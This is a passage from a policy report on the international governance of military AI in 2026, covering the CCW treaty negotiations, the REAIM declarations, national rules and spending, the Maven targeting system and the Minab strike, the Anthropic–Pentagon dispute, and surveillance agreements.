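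- 76 had said by September 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text then before the CCW's expert group. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55% of its 128 members.

Some members of the last group have never explicitly supported a binding instrument, so that group is not simply a more committed part of the 130. Still, the counts show why it can be fair to say both that most of the world wants a treaty and that most of the world has not agreed to negotiate this one.

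### The CCW conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so at their review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, the CCW's parties had to decide what should follow. Governments brought very different proposals.

| Proposed or supported by | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Seven states from several regions | 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol, all in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming chair of the relevant committee | A draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiation in each year |
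| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations on an instrument, with its legal force left open |
| United States | Five years of talks towards a non-binding text |
| Russia | No public proposal beforehand, but a record of resisting binding rules |

Schialer's plan was for a protocol to the CCW, which would be a treaty with binding rules. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer released the plan on 23 October, while preparing to chair the committee. It was therefore a chair's attempt at a compromise as well as a proposal from Peru.

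The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the American proposal and a Human Rights Watch official's description of the joint British, French and German one. France and Germany seem to have backed two positions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, both had joined about 50 states in October in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, and Britain had not. If that is right, France and Germany probably preferred a protocol but were preparing to settle for less.

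Signs of trouble had appeared in September, when the expert group met to finish its report. Most delegations supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, quotes a senior diplomat as saying that the American position had hardened over six months. The United States had formally asked at least six countries to back its view of the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus. That is possible, because a single objection can block a text under the CCW's consensus rule, so a government that only wanted to block the draft would not have needed allies.

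Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference, and its objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. A clear majority still backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed how the proposal then weakened:

| Time | What the draft mandate called for |
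|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either to "negotiate" or to "consider and formulate", and either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
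| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiating an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates told Løvold that Russia's head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. Whether or not this was true, the claim worked as a bargaining position, because the majority kept making concessions to Russia. The states that wanted a treaty had already dropped their main demand before the final argument over "negotiate". The 2:00 draft no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.

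Under the final mandate, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

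Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This is largely right, since either can veto a binding protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026. But the United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding result, and it accepted two years without settling whether the result would be binding. If the American government in 2028 were more favourable to a binding protocol, a draft would already exist.

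### What the refusers say

The United States argues, mainly on legal grounds, that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, as it does every other weapon, and that voluntary guidelines are enough to help states apply it. Bruun and colleagues report that American delegates in the expert group accepted that human control and judgement help states comply with the law but denied that the law requires them. Russia also considers existing law sufficient, and argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Le Poidevin lists India and Turkey among the states that share the American preference for guidelines.

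This argument explains opposition to a treaty better than it explains the US refusal to endorse Pathways to Action. That document was voluntary and deferred to existing law, and the United States had endorsed two similar texts. The change of administration is the more likely reason.

China's delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang, said that countries should abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control and work through the United Nations, according to the foreign ministry's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. He said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces but would not engage in an AI arms race. That last promise is very weak, because every state in a race can say that it is only meeting its own needs.

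Li's account gives no reason why China declined to endorse the text. Jin Liang, a journalist at the state-run Beijing Daily, offered some, though they are not an official statement. Jin argued that terms such as "responsible use" are vague, and that the text could entrench Western dominance because it does nothing to offset the advantage of countries that developed military AI early. In Jin's view, China is catching up and wants to keep its freedom to develop and deploy the technology. Jin also thought that the United States was protecting its lead, and that both countries feared a rival would break rules that nobody could verify. Jin called this a "prisoner's dilemma", a term the Dutch defence minister also used at the summit.

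China's preference for the UN is consistent with its advice at the 2023 summit, but China still endorsed that summit's text. In 2024 it rejected the Blueprint, reportedly over the sentence on nuclear weapons, and in December 2025 it abstained in a UN vote on autonomous weapons. The choice of forum can therefore explain only part of China's behaviour. Jin's point about catching up probably explains more, since rules that seem harmless to a country with finished systems could delay one still building them.

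### Whether stronger states commit less

The 2026 list of endorsers only partly fits the common claim that states become less willing to accept limits as they become more capable. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and India are absent from it, but Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, which all have advanced arms industries, endorsed Pathways to Action. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with AI-assisted drones, also endorsed it.

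Three of the nine nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) endorsed the 2026 text, or 33%, compared with 42 of the other 184 UN members, or 23%. Nuclear weapons are a crude measure of military strength, and with only nine states in one group the difference means little, but it does not show that stronger states are less likely to endorse such texts. Most of the 148 UN members that did not endorse it have hardly any military AI.

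Changes over time also count against the claim. The United States was already a leader in military AI when it endorsed the texts of 2023 and 2024. China supported the Call to Action but rejected the Blueprint only 19 months later.

Capability matters more when the rules might be binding. Automated Decision Research found that eight (31%) of the 26 countries that spoke most often in the expert group in March 2026 did not support a binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the director of Stop Killer Robots as saying that only about a dozen states worldwide oppose one. The most active countries include many of the main arms producers, but also Panama and Cuba. The comparison is imperfect because "does not support" is broader than "opposes", and states that dislike a text have more reason to speak about it.

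The middle group behaves similarly. Türkiye and Britain both endorsed Pathways to Action, but Türkiye prefers guidelines to a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Britain wanted to leave the legal force of the Geneva instrument open. These cases suggest that capable states resist rules that might constrain them, and that voluntary texts usually constrain them little. Ukraine is the clearest example. A country fighting for its survival is unlikely to have accepted a text that kept useful weapons from its troops, so its endorsement suggests that Pathways to Action does not do so. Because of this same selection problem, a long list of capable endorsers could be a sign of weak rules.

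### Middle powers or binding law

Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers to continue REAIM with or without the United States and China. The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain have hosted its summits, and it never depended on the great powers for leadership. Armies are adopting AI now, often with patchy policies and no way to learn from one another, while UN talks move at a "glacial pace" and risk losing touch with the technology. REAIM could help smaller armed forces develop expertise and agree on practical rules. The organisers would still invite the United States and China, but should not worry too much about whether they come. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this makes a broad consensus less likely, but think waiting for Washington to settle its policy would be worse.

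RSIS is more doubtful. The 2026 summit ended without indicating whether there would be a fourth, and RSIS thinks that REAIM, after three documents, should turn to putting safeguards into practice. That could do some good even without the great powers. For example, a navy buying its first targeting software could copy another member's test procedures. But it would do little about an arms race. Horowitz and Kahn want to reduce the risks "without constraining states from using this important technology", and do not aim to slow an arms race.

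Campaigners think this is far too little. Before the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots told states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The group argues partly from urgency, because autonomous weapons are reaching the battlefield while diplomats debate wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross says humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the particular risks of these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure in Geneva would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

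The campaigners want different rules as well as more binding ones. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. These bans would come much closer to limiting acquisition than anything in the REAIM texts.

The two sides disagree most about what a treaty could achieve without the major military powers. Since the CCW gives every member a veto, states that want binding rules may have to negotiate through the General Assembly or outside the UN. Governments went outside the UN to negotiate the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters of this route hope a ban will make a weapon so disreputable that even states outside the treaty avoid it.

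The mine treaty offers some evidence that a ban can restrain even countries that don't join it. The United States never joined but used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991. That restraint weakened when the danger grew. In 2024 the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. If a binding treaty could not keep those countries from returning to a fairly cheap and simple weapon, one might not keep them from autonomous drones either, especially if Russia had never joined it.

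States can also support both voluntary texts and a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed Pathways to Action and were among the seven countries that led the push for a binding protocol in Geneva. Campaigners worry that voluntary texts will replace a treaty, and the United States offered guidelines in Geneva as an alternative to one. But for these four governments, at least, endorsing a voluntary text has not weakened support for binding law.

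## What states did with military AI after endorsing

### National rules and where they came from

The main American rules on autonomous weapons predate all of the declarations. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last revised it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Hague summit. It requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon can meet this standard, even if nobody controls the weapon by hand. The directive doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets.

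The directive mostly sets procedures. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Testers check that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it stops or requests instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, they test it again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need".

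The Political Declaration's measures on oversight, testing and shutdown resemble these rules but can't have caused them, because the rules came first. The 2023 revision of the rules was modest. In a Pentagon news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the core as unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, reorganisation within the department and the security environment. CNAS (2023) compared the old and new versions and found "lots of minor changes".

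In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered a further update to the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, but does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Trump also wants annual reviews, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out.

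In the same memorandum, Trump rescinded Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from removing people from steps critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Seoul Blueprint contains almost the same commitment. This may be the closest match between an international promise and a national rule, and the rule lasted 20 months. But its wording dates from 2022, so the Seoul summit probably didn't produce it. Rescinding the rule also doesn't show that anyone in Washington wants to automate a nuclear launch.

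Congress may write stricter rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. People would have to be able to intervene in a weapon's operation, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how systems selected targets and a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from nuclear targeting.

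Pathways to Action, which the United States had declined to endorse four months earlier, recommends much of this. The draft largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators and builds on the directive. When Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary two days later to object to a rushed rewrite of the directive, he didn't mention any declaration either. Gallego (2026) warned of friendly fire, harm to civilians, and allies closing their bases to American forces after an accident. He presumably thought these arguments would persuade the Pentagon more than a promise to other governments would.

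The British and French rules also have domestic origins. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, dates from November 2024, after the first two REAIM summits, but it implements ethical principles that the ministry published in June 2022, before the first summit. France set out its approach in a task force report in September 2019, two months before the CCW's guiding principles. It created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 to carry out that strategy, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student survey for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

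The best evidence that the summits changed national policy comes from countries with less military AI. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that UNIDIR ran in 2025 for the REAIM hosts. Governments reported new AI strategies, military doctrines and risk policies since 2024, and one had a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. Afina thinks this progress shows the "catalytic effect" of regular regional talks.

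That may be right, but the governments were describing their own progress to the organisers of the talks, and two of the hosts, South Korea and Spain, paid for the study. Some of the strategies are general and only might apply to armed forces. Kazakhstan or Ghana could easily have written a national AI strategy after ChatGPT's release without any summit. But most of the governments consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad, and many said they lacked expertise. A ready-made list of questions for suppliers would help such governments more than it would help the Pentagon.

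| National rule or policy | Date | Where it came from | Likely without the declarations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2012, revised January 2023 | Pentagon policy | Yes |
| French defence AI strategy | 2019, with a new agency in 2024 | A ministry task force | Yes |
| British JSP 936 | November 2024 | The ministry's principles of 2022 | Probably |
| US Senate draft | June 2026 | Directive 3000.09 and several bills | Yes |
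| Policies reported to UNIDIR | Mostly 2024–25 | Mixed, perhaps including the REAIM talks | Unclear |

### Spending, programmes and deployments

These rules do not cap what armed forces may buy. The four governments below all endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and have kept buying military AI.

| State | Other texts endorsed | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Political Declaration, Blueprint | $13.4 billion requested for autonomy and autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year |
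| China | None of the later REAIM texts | Official defence budget up 7.2% in both 2024 and 2025, with no published figure for AI |
| France | Political Declaration, Blueprint, Pathways to Action | €2 billion planned for defence AI by 2030, including a €50 million Airbus contract announced in December 2025 |
| Britain | Political Declaration, Blueprint, Pathways to Action | More than £4 billion for autonomous systems and more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", both announced in 2025 |

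The figures aren't comparable. The American figure covers a single year and includes a lot of hardware, the French one covers several years of AI alone, and China's total would include soldiers' pay as well as any AI spending.

American policy has moved fastest in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI and for AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (both quoted in Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). By July, he had also ordered the department to create a single manager for unmanned systems, reporting directly to its top leadership (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026).

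On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the armed services' scattered drone programmes. According to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to start work by 1 October. A new command needs authority from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass a law. They described the command's mission as rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

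China publishes much less. Hiebert describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests issued since 2022. The study found prototypes of AI that could pilot unmanned combat vehicles, track ships, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Grantland and colleagues add that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled an autonomous combat vehicle in early 2025 that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also cite a Brookings judgement that outsiders cannot assess with high confidence how mature these systems are or which of them are in service.

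France signed a framework agreement with the AI company Mistral in January 2026, one month before endorsing Pathways to Action. The French armed forces are to use Mistral's models first in areas such as maritime surveillance, and later in intelligence and cyber operations.

There is no public record of any government cancelling, delaying or shrinking a military AI programme because of a declaration. Programmes do fall behind schedule, but for other reasons. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It was still promoting the plan that November, when the United States published the final Political Declaration. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported on the programme's technology and staffing problems that same month. By the deadline the programme had delivered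 hundreds of systems. The Wall Street Journal blamed the shortfall on unreliable equipment, slow manufacturing and poor software for controlling drones from different makers.

A minister could drop a military AI programme because of a declaration without saying so publicly, so the lack of a known case doesn't prove that none exists. But such cases are probably rare, because none of the declarations caps military AI.

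Export controls on advanced chips have probably done more than the declarations to slow an army's acquisition of AI. Grantland and colleagues report that American controls have forced Chinese defence firms and agencies to use older technology. The controls legally bind the companies that sell the chips, and the United States imposed them without China's consent. They may not work for long, since China is trying to produce 70% of its semiconductor supply chain at home by 2028. They may also have worsened the rivalry that the declarations were supposed to calm.

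### Why comparing endorsers with other states proves little

Endorsers probably have better rules than other states, but that would not show that endorsing made them write the rules, because the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described arises here too.

Comparing endorsers with other governments can overstate a declaration's effect if many endorsers already had the relevant rules. Suppose 60 of 100 governments endorse a declaration, and two years later 45 of the 60 endorsers (75%) have rules on testing military AI, compared with 10 of the 40 others (25%). If 42 of the endorsers and 8 of the others had such rules before the declaration, then only 3 of the 18 endorsers that lacked rules wrote them (17%), compared with 2 of the 32 others (6%). The gap is then about 10 percentage points instead of 50, and it depends on what three governments did.

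A state's existing policy can also shape the agreement it endorses, as when American officials promoted a declaration that resembled their own directive. A war or a new technology can lead a state both to endorse an agreement and to write its own rules. Researchers can usually read those rules but cannot see whether officers follow them. Nine months after the directive's 2023 revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would say little about the reviews it had carried out under the directive.

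Some data would be more useful:

- Drafts and internal records could show whether officials added a safeguard because of a declaration, or cited the declaration for a safeguard they already had.
- A US law requires annual reports to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and another requires notice of waivers. If those numbers became public, analysts could compare reviews before and after the United States stopped supporting the REAIM texts. The change of administration would still complicate the comparison.
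- Directive 3000.09 leaves out systems that aren't weapons, while the Political Declaration covers all military AI. New American safeguards for decision-support software after 2023 would therefore be better evidence of the declaration's influence than new safeguards for weapons.
- UNIDIR or a REAIM host could offer help with writing rules to 20 interested armies, and choose by lottery which ten get it in the first year. The difference after a year would measure the effect of the help. That isn't quite the effect of endorsing, but it's close to what REAIM's supporters now want it to provide.

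None of this would help researchers much in judging whether endorsing affected acquisition. They would need to know how much a state had planned to buy before it endorsed, and defence ministries tend to keep such plans secret.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested the principles in combat. American forces used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

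Press reports citing American officials blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven was running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Hiebert cites reports that American forces used Claude to assess intelligence, plan strikes and play out battlefield scenarios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

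Palantir and the officials could both be right. A database may list a school as a barracks because the entry is years out of date. The software may then correctly match the building to the entry and recommend it as a target, and an officer may approve the strike because the system has been right all day. The missile would hit a school even though the software worked as intended.

The United States had endorsed three texts that applied. Under the Political Declaration, personnel should exercise appropriate care, and operators and commanders should understand a system's limits well enough to resist automation bias. The Seoul Blueprint calls for appropriate human involvement. If the officials' account is accurate, the failure to resist automation bias would be the clearest departure from these principles. But outsiders cannot check this without knowing how old the imagery was, who received the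 warnings and how much time the approving officer had.

The pace of the strikes doesn't show how long people spent on each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but five teams sharing the work would have had about seven minutes per target, and 50 teams would have had 72 minutes. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets weeks earlier.

The directive on autonomy would have been little help, because Maven recommends targets for a person to formally approve, so the software is not a weapon under American rules. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places responsibility for lawful use with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The Pentagon also says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the Congressional Research Service explains that the directive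 allows weapons that select and engage targets with no further human action. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise identifies the most urgent problem as the spread of modern AI into many kinds of military work, rather than autonomy as such.

No endorsing government is known to have invoked a declaration over Minab. One reason may be that the law of war offers a stronger basis for accusing the United States, since it already obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The declarations also provide no body to hear complaints, and the United States can decide for itself that an investigation's findings aren't "appropriate information" to release under the Political Declaration. Pathways to Action is more specific about reporting incidents, but the United States declined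 to endorse it three weeks before the war.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February, the day before the war began, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors. The company had refused to license Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not oppose such weapons in principle, but first wanted assurance that the models would not mistakenly target civilians or friendly troops. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It signed a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day but gave itself six months to remove Claude, which American forces were using in Iran within hours.

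Anthropic wanted its contract to set limits stricter than American policy. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons after review, and neither law nor policy required the company's limit on them. The military declarations would have helped Anthropic little, because none that the United States endorsed bans such weapons. Anthropic's worry about reliability resembles the Political Declaration's measures on testing and defined uses, but in published accounts neither side relied on that text. The argument over surveillance concerned the rights of people in the United States, which the military declarations don't address.

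There is a reasonable case for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, which they can't do with a software company, and no general wants a supplier to be able to switch off a system mid-battle. But this position left the government as the only judge of whether its own use was safe enough. It had also promised other governments that its testing would be "appropriate and rigorous", but had given them no way to enforce that promise.

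The presidential memorandum in June requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that people largely see this rule as a response to Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court. Trump also forbade "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which does not rule out surveillance that the law allows. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service.

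Suppliers can still limit use in less direct ways. OpenAI's national security chief said its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them out of drones and other equipment that has to work without a connection. A model in the cloud could still recommend a target, as Claude may have done inside Maven. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, told Foreign Policy that rewarding the first company willing to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". That race would be between companies in one country, and no agreement between states is aimed at it.

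### Arms race or ordinary modernisation

Officials' statements provide some of the best evidence of an arms race, which rising budgets alone do not show. In the June memorandum, Trump complained that competitors had kept deploying military AI while bureaucracy slowed the United States, and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". American defence officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that arms race dynamics are already observable, and expect smaller wars to speed them up because rivals will see which systems work.

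But armies also have reasons to buy AI that are unrelated to a rival's AI. When Hegseth announced the new command, he described cheap drones defeating expensive weapons and compared them to English longbows at the Battle of Agincourt in 1415. An army that learned this from the war in Ukraine would want drones whatever China was doing. The Georgetown researchers suggest that Chinese leaders want automation partly because they distrust their own officers. Xi Jinping has purged more than half of his top officers since 2022. France wants to depend less on foreign suppliers.

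*Artificial Urgency*, a 2026 Just Security commentary on the A Coruña summit, goes further and describes the fear of falling behind as fabricated by marketing and by governments showing off. It says armies are rushing to buy solutions to problems they haven't defined. This is surely partly true, though after Iran it is harder to argue that military AI is mostly hype. An exaggerated fear can drive an arms race just as an accurate one can, though better information might slow a race driven by exaggeration.

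The label fits Russia and Ukraine best, because each adapts its drones and software to what the other did the month before. Russia has built programs that extract coordinates from drone video and calculate artillery fire, and by 2025 it was collecting battlefield data on a large scale to improve its tactics. Russia endorsed none of the REAIM texts and Ukraine endorsed the latest, but both have automated as fast as they can.

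The United States and China are probably in a military AI arms race, but this is not proven. An arms race requires each side to react to the other. The American reaction to China is well documented, but there is much less public evidence that China is reacting to American military AI in particular.

How much any agreement could achieve depends on how much military AI spending is driven by fear of rivals rather than by the technology's usefulness. Suppose an army would raise its AI budget from $10 billion to $14 billion because drones are cheap and work well, and fear of a rival adds another $2 billion. Even perfect reassurance would save only that $2 billion. If fear instead accounted for $4 billion of the increase and usefulness for $2 billion, a good agreement could save up to $4 billion.

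### Whether responsible-use principles make adoption easier

Some critics suspect that principles of responsible use mostly help armies buy more AI. The 2023 revision of the American directive gives them some support. Breaking Defense reported that it added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, "while not actually imposing any major new limitations". Supporters of robotic weapons found the revision helpful. News reports had often described such weapons as banned, which may well have made officers hesitate to submit proposals, and a flowchart showing the path to approval would encourage them to go ahead.

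Politicians who favour safeguards also say openly that they want more of the technology. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), on which most of the Senate draft is based, would set policy on "maximizing autonomy" as well as rules for review. In its own text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

Defenders reply that safer adoption is the stated purpose of these principles, so critics have not uncovered anything hidden. Governments in the UNIDIR consultations made a similar point when they described legal compliance and military effectiveness as mutually reinforcing. This is a fair defence against the charge of hypocrisy, but anyone who makes it also concedes that nobody should expect the principles to slow acquisition.

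The events of 2026 suggest that the critics' claim is too simple. Hegseth and Trump have described existing procedures as barriers, and Gallego feared that the rewrite of the directive would cut testing short. If safeguards only made adoption easier, an administration in a hurry would want to keep them all. Clear rules probably speed up adoption when officers are unsure what they may do, but slow it down when officers would otherwise go ahead.

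Which effect is larger depends partly on how many people can do the checking. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office ensure that autonomous weapons work against a realistic enemy, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Suppose the office can properly test 30 systems a year now and could test ten after the cut. If 30 systems still arrived each year, 20 would have to wait or most would get a much shallower test. A command that has to be operating by October 2027 is unlikely to wait.

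## Surveillance agreements and the conduct of their signatories

Governments have also made non-binding promises about surveillance, and outsiders can check these against conduct more easily than they can check military promises. If a government infects a journalist's phone with spyware, the journalist can have a laboratory examine the phone, but nobody outside an army can examine its targeting program. The evidence emerges slowly, though, and several governments now criticised for spying had made no promises when the spying took place.

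### What governments promised

| Text | Governments | Subject | AI | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement's surveillance controls (from 2012) | 42 | Exports of interception and hacking tools | Not mentioned | None, though members exchange information |
| Freedom Online Coalition principles (March 2023) | 36 | Governments' own surveillance | A main subject | None |
| Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative code (March 2023) | 24 at launch | Exports that could lead to abuses | Not mentioned | None, though members meet regularly |
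| Joint statement on commercial spyware (March 2023) | 11 at launch, 21 by September 2024 | Use and export of spyware | Not mentioned | None |
| Pall Mall declaration (February 2024) | 25 at launch, plus two regional bodies | Commercial hacking tools | Not mentioned | None |
| Pall Mall Code of Practice (April 2025) | 21 at launch, 27 by November 2026 | Purchase, use and export of those tools | Mentioned once, as background | None, though supporters "intend to" review progress |

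The Freedom Online Coalition's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) deal most directly with AI. The coalition is a group of governments that promote internet freedom. Its principles cover internet controls that suppress rights, big-data tools that help governments target critics and minorities, and video surveillance that uses AI to "persistently identify and monitor people without an appropriate legal basis". Under the principles, governments should test their systems, look for bias, train operators and give victims a way to seek redress.

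Each country provides its own oversight, and the wording about a legal basis gives governments wide latitude. If a parliament authorised face recognition on 10,000 street cameras, for example, the government could argue that the principles did not apply to that system, provided that the law also respected the country's human rights obligations.

The other texts mainly govern tools related to surveillance AI, such as spyware. The *Joint Statement on Efforts to Counter the Proliferation & Misuse of Commercial Spyware* (2024) commits its signatories to "robust guardrails" on their own use of spyware and to preventing exports to customers likely to use it for malicious hacking, but does not bar them from buying it. Eleven governments issued the statement in March 2023, and six more, including Poland's, joined on 18 March 2024, according to the UK government's *Efforts to counter the proliferation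 and misuse of commercial spyware*.

The export code is broader. Under the *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, as published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), governments "make efforts" to control any civilian technology that a buyer could misuse for serious human rights abuses. A government could apply that to face-recognition cameras, although the code doesn't name them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) lists the 24 governments that initially endorsed the code. Italy, Greece, Poland and Hungary were not among them.

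Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024. It covers spyware, hackers for hire and the trade in undisclosed software flaws. The declaration from that first conference, in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), is short and says in general terms that people should not use such tools in ways that threaten human rights, or without safeguards and oversight. The follow-up, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), is the most detailed of the surveillance texts, with 47 practices under four headings.

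Some of these practices are fairly definite. Governments should record who authorised each use of a hacking tool, have a court or another independent body review such use, and license exports only to a specific customer for a defined lawful purpose. But 17 of the 47 begin with the word "exploring". Supporters are to explore opportunities to exclude irresponsible companies from government contracts, to report on their own oversight, and to update export controls. A government could arguably comply with these commitments by holding one meeting on each subject and taking no further action.

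In November 2026, 14 governments endorsed a companion set of guidelines for companies, at a conference that 43 countries attended. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that, under the guidelines, companies should vet customers and stop sales where serious misuse is a credible risk, but face no penalty if they don't. The United States endorsed the guidelines, so the administration that declined to endorse Pathways to Action in February does not reject every voluntary text.

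Campaigners had wanted more, including mandatory "kill switches" that would let a company disable its spyware remotely. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank that takes part in the process, said that countries were acting at a national level but that there was no mechanism for reporting or tracking what they did.

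### The Wassenaar Arrangement

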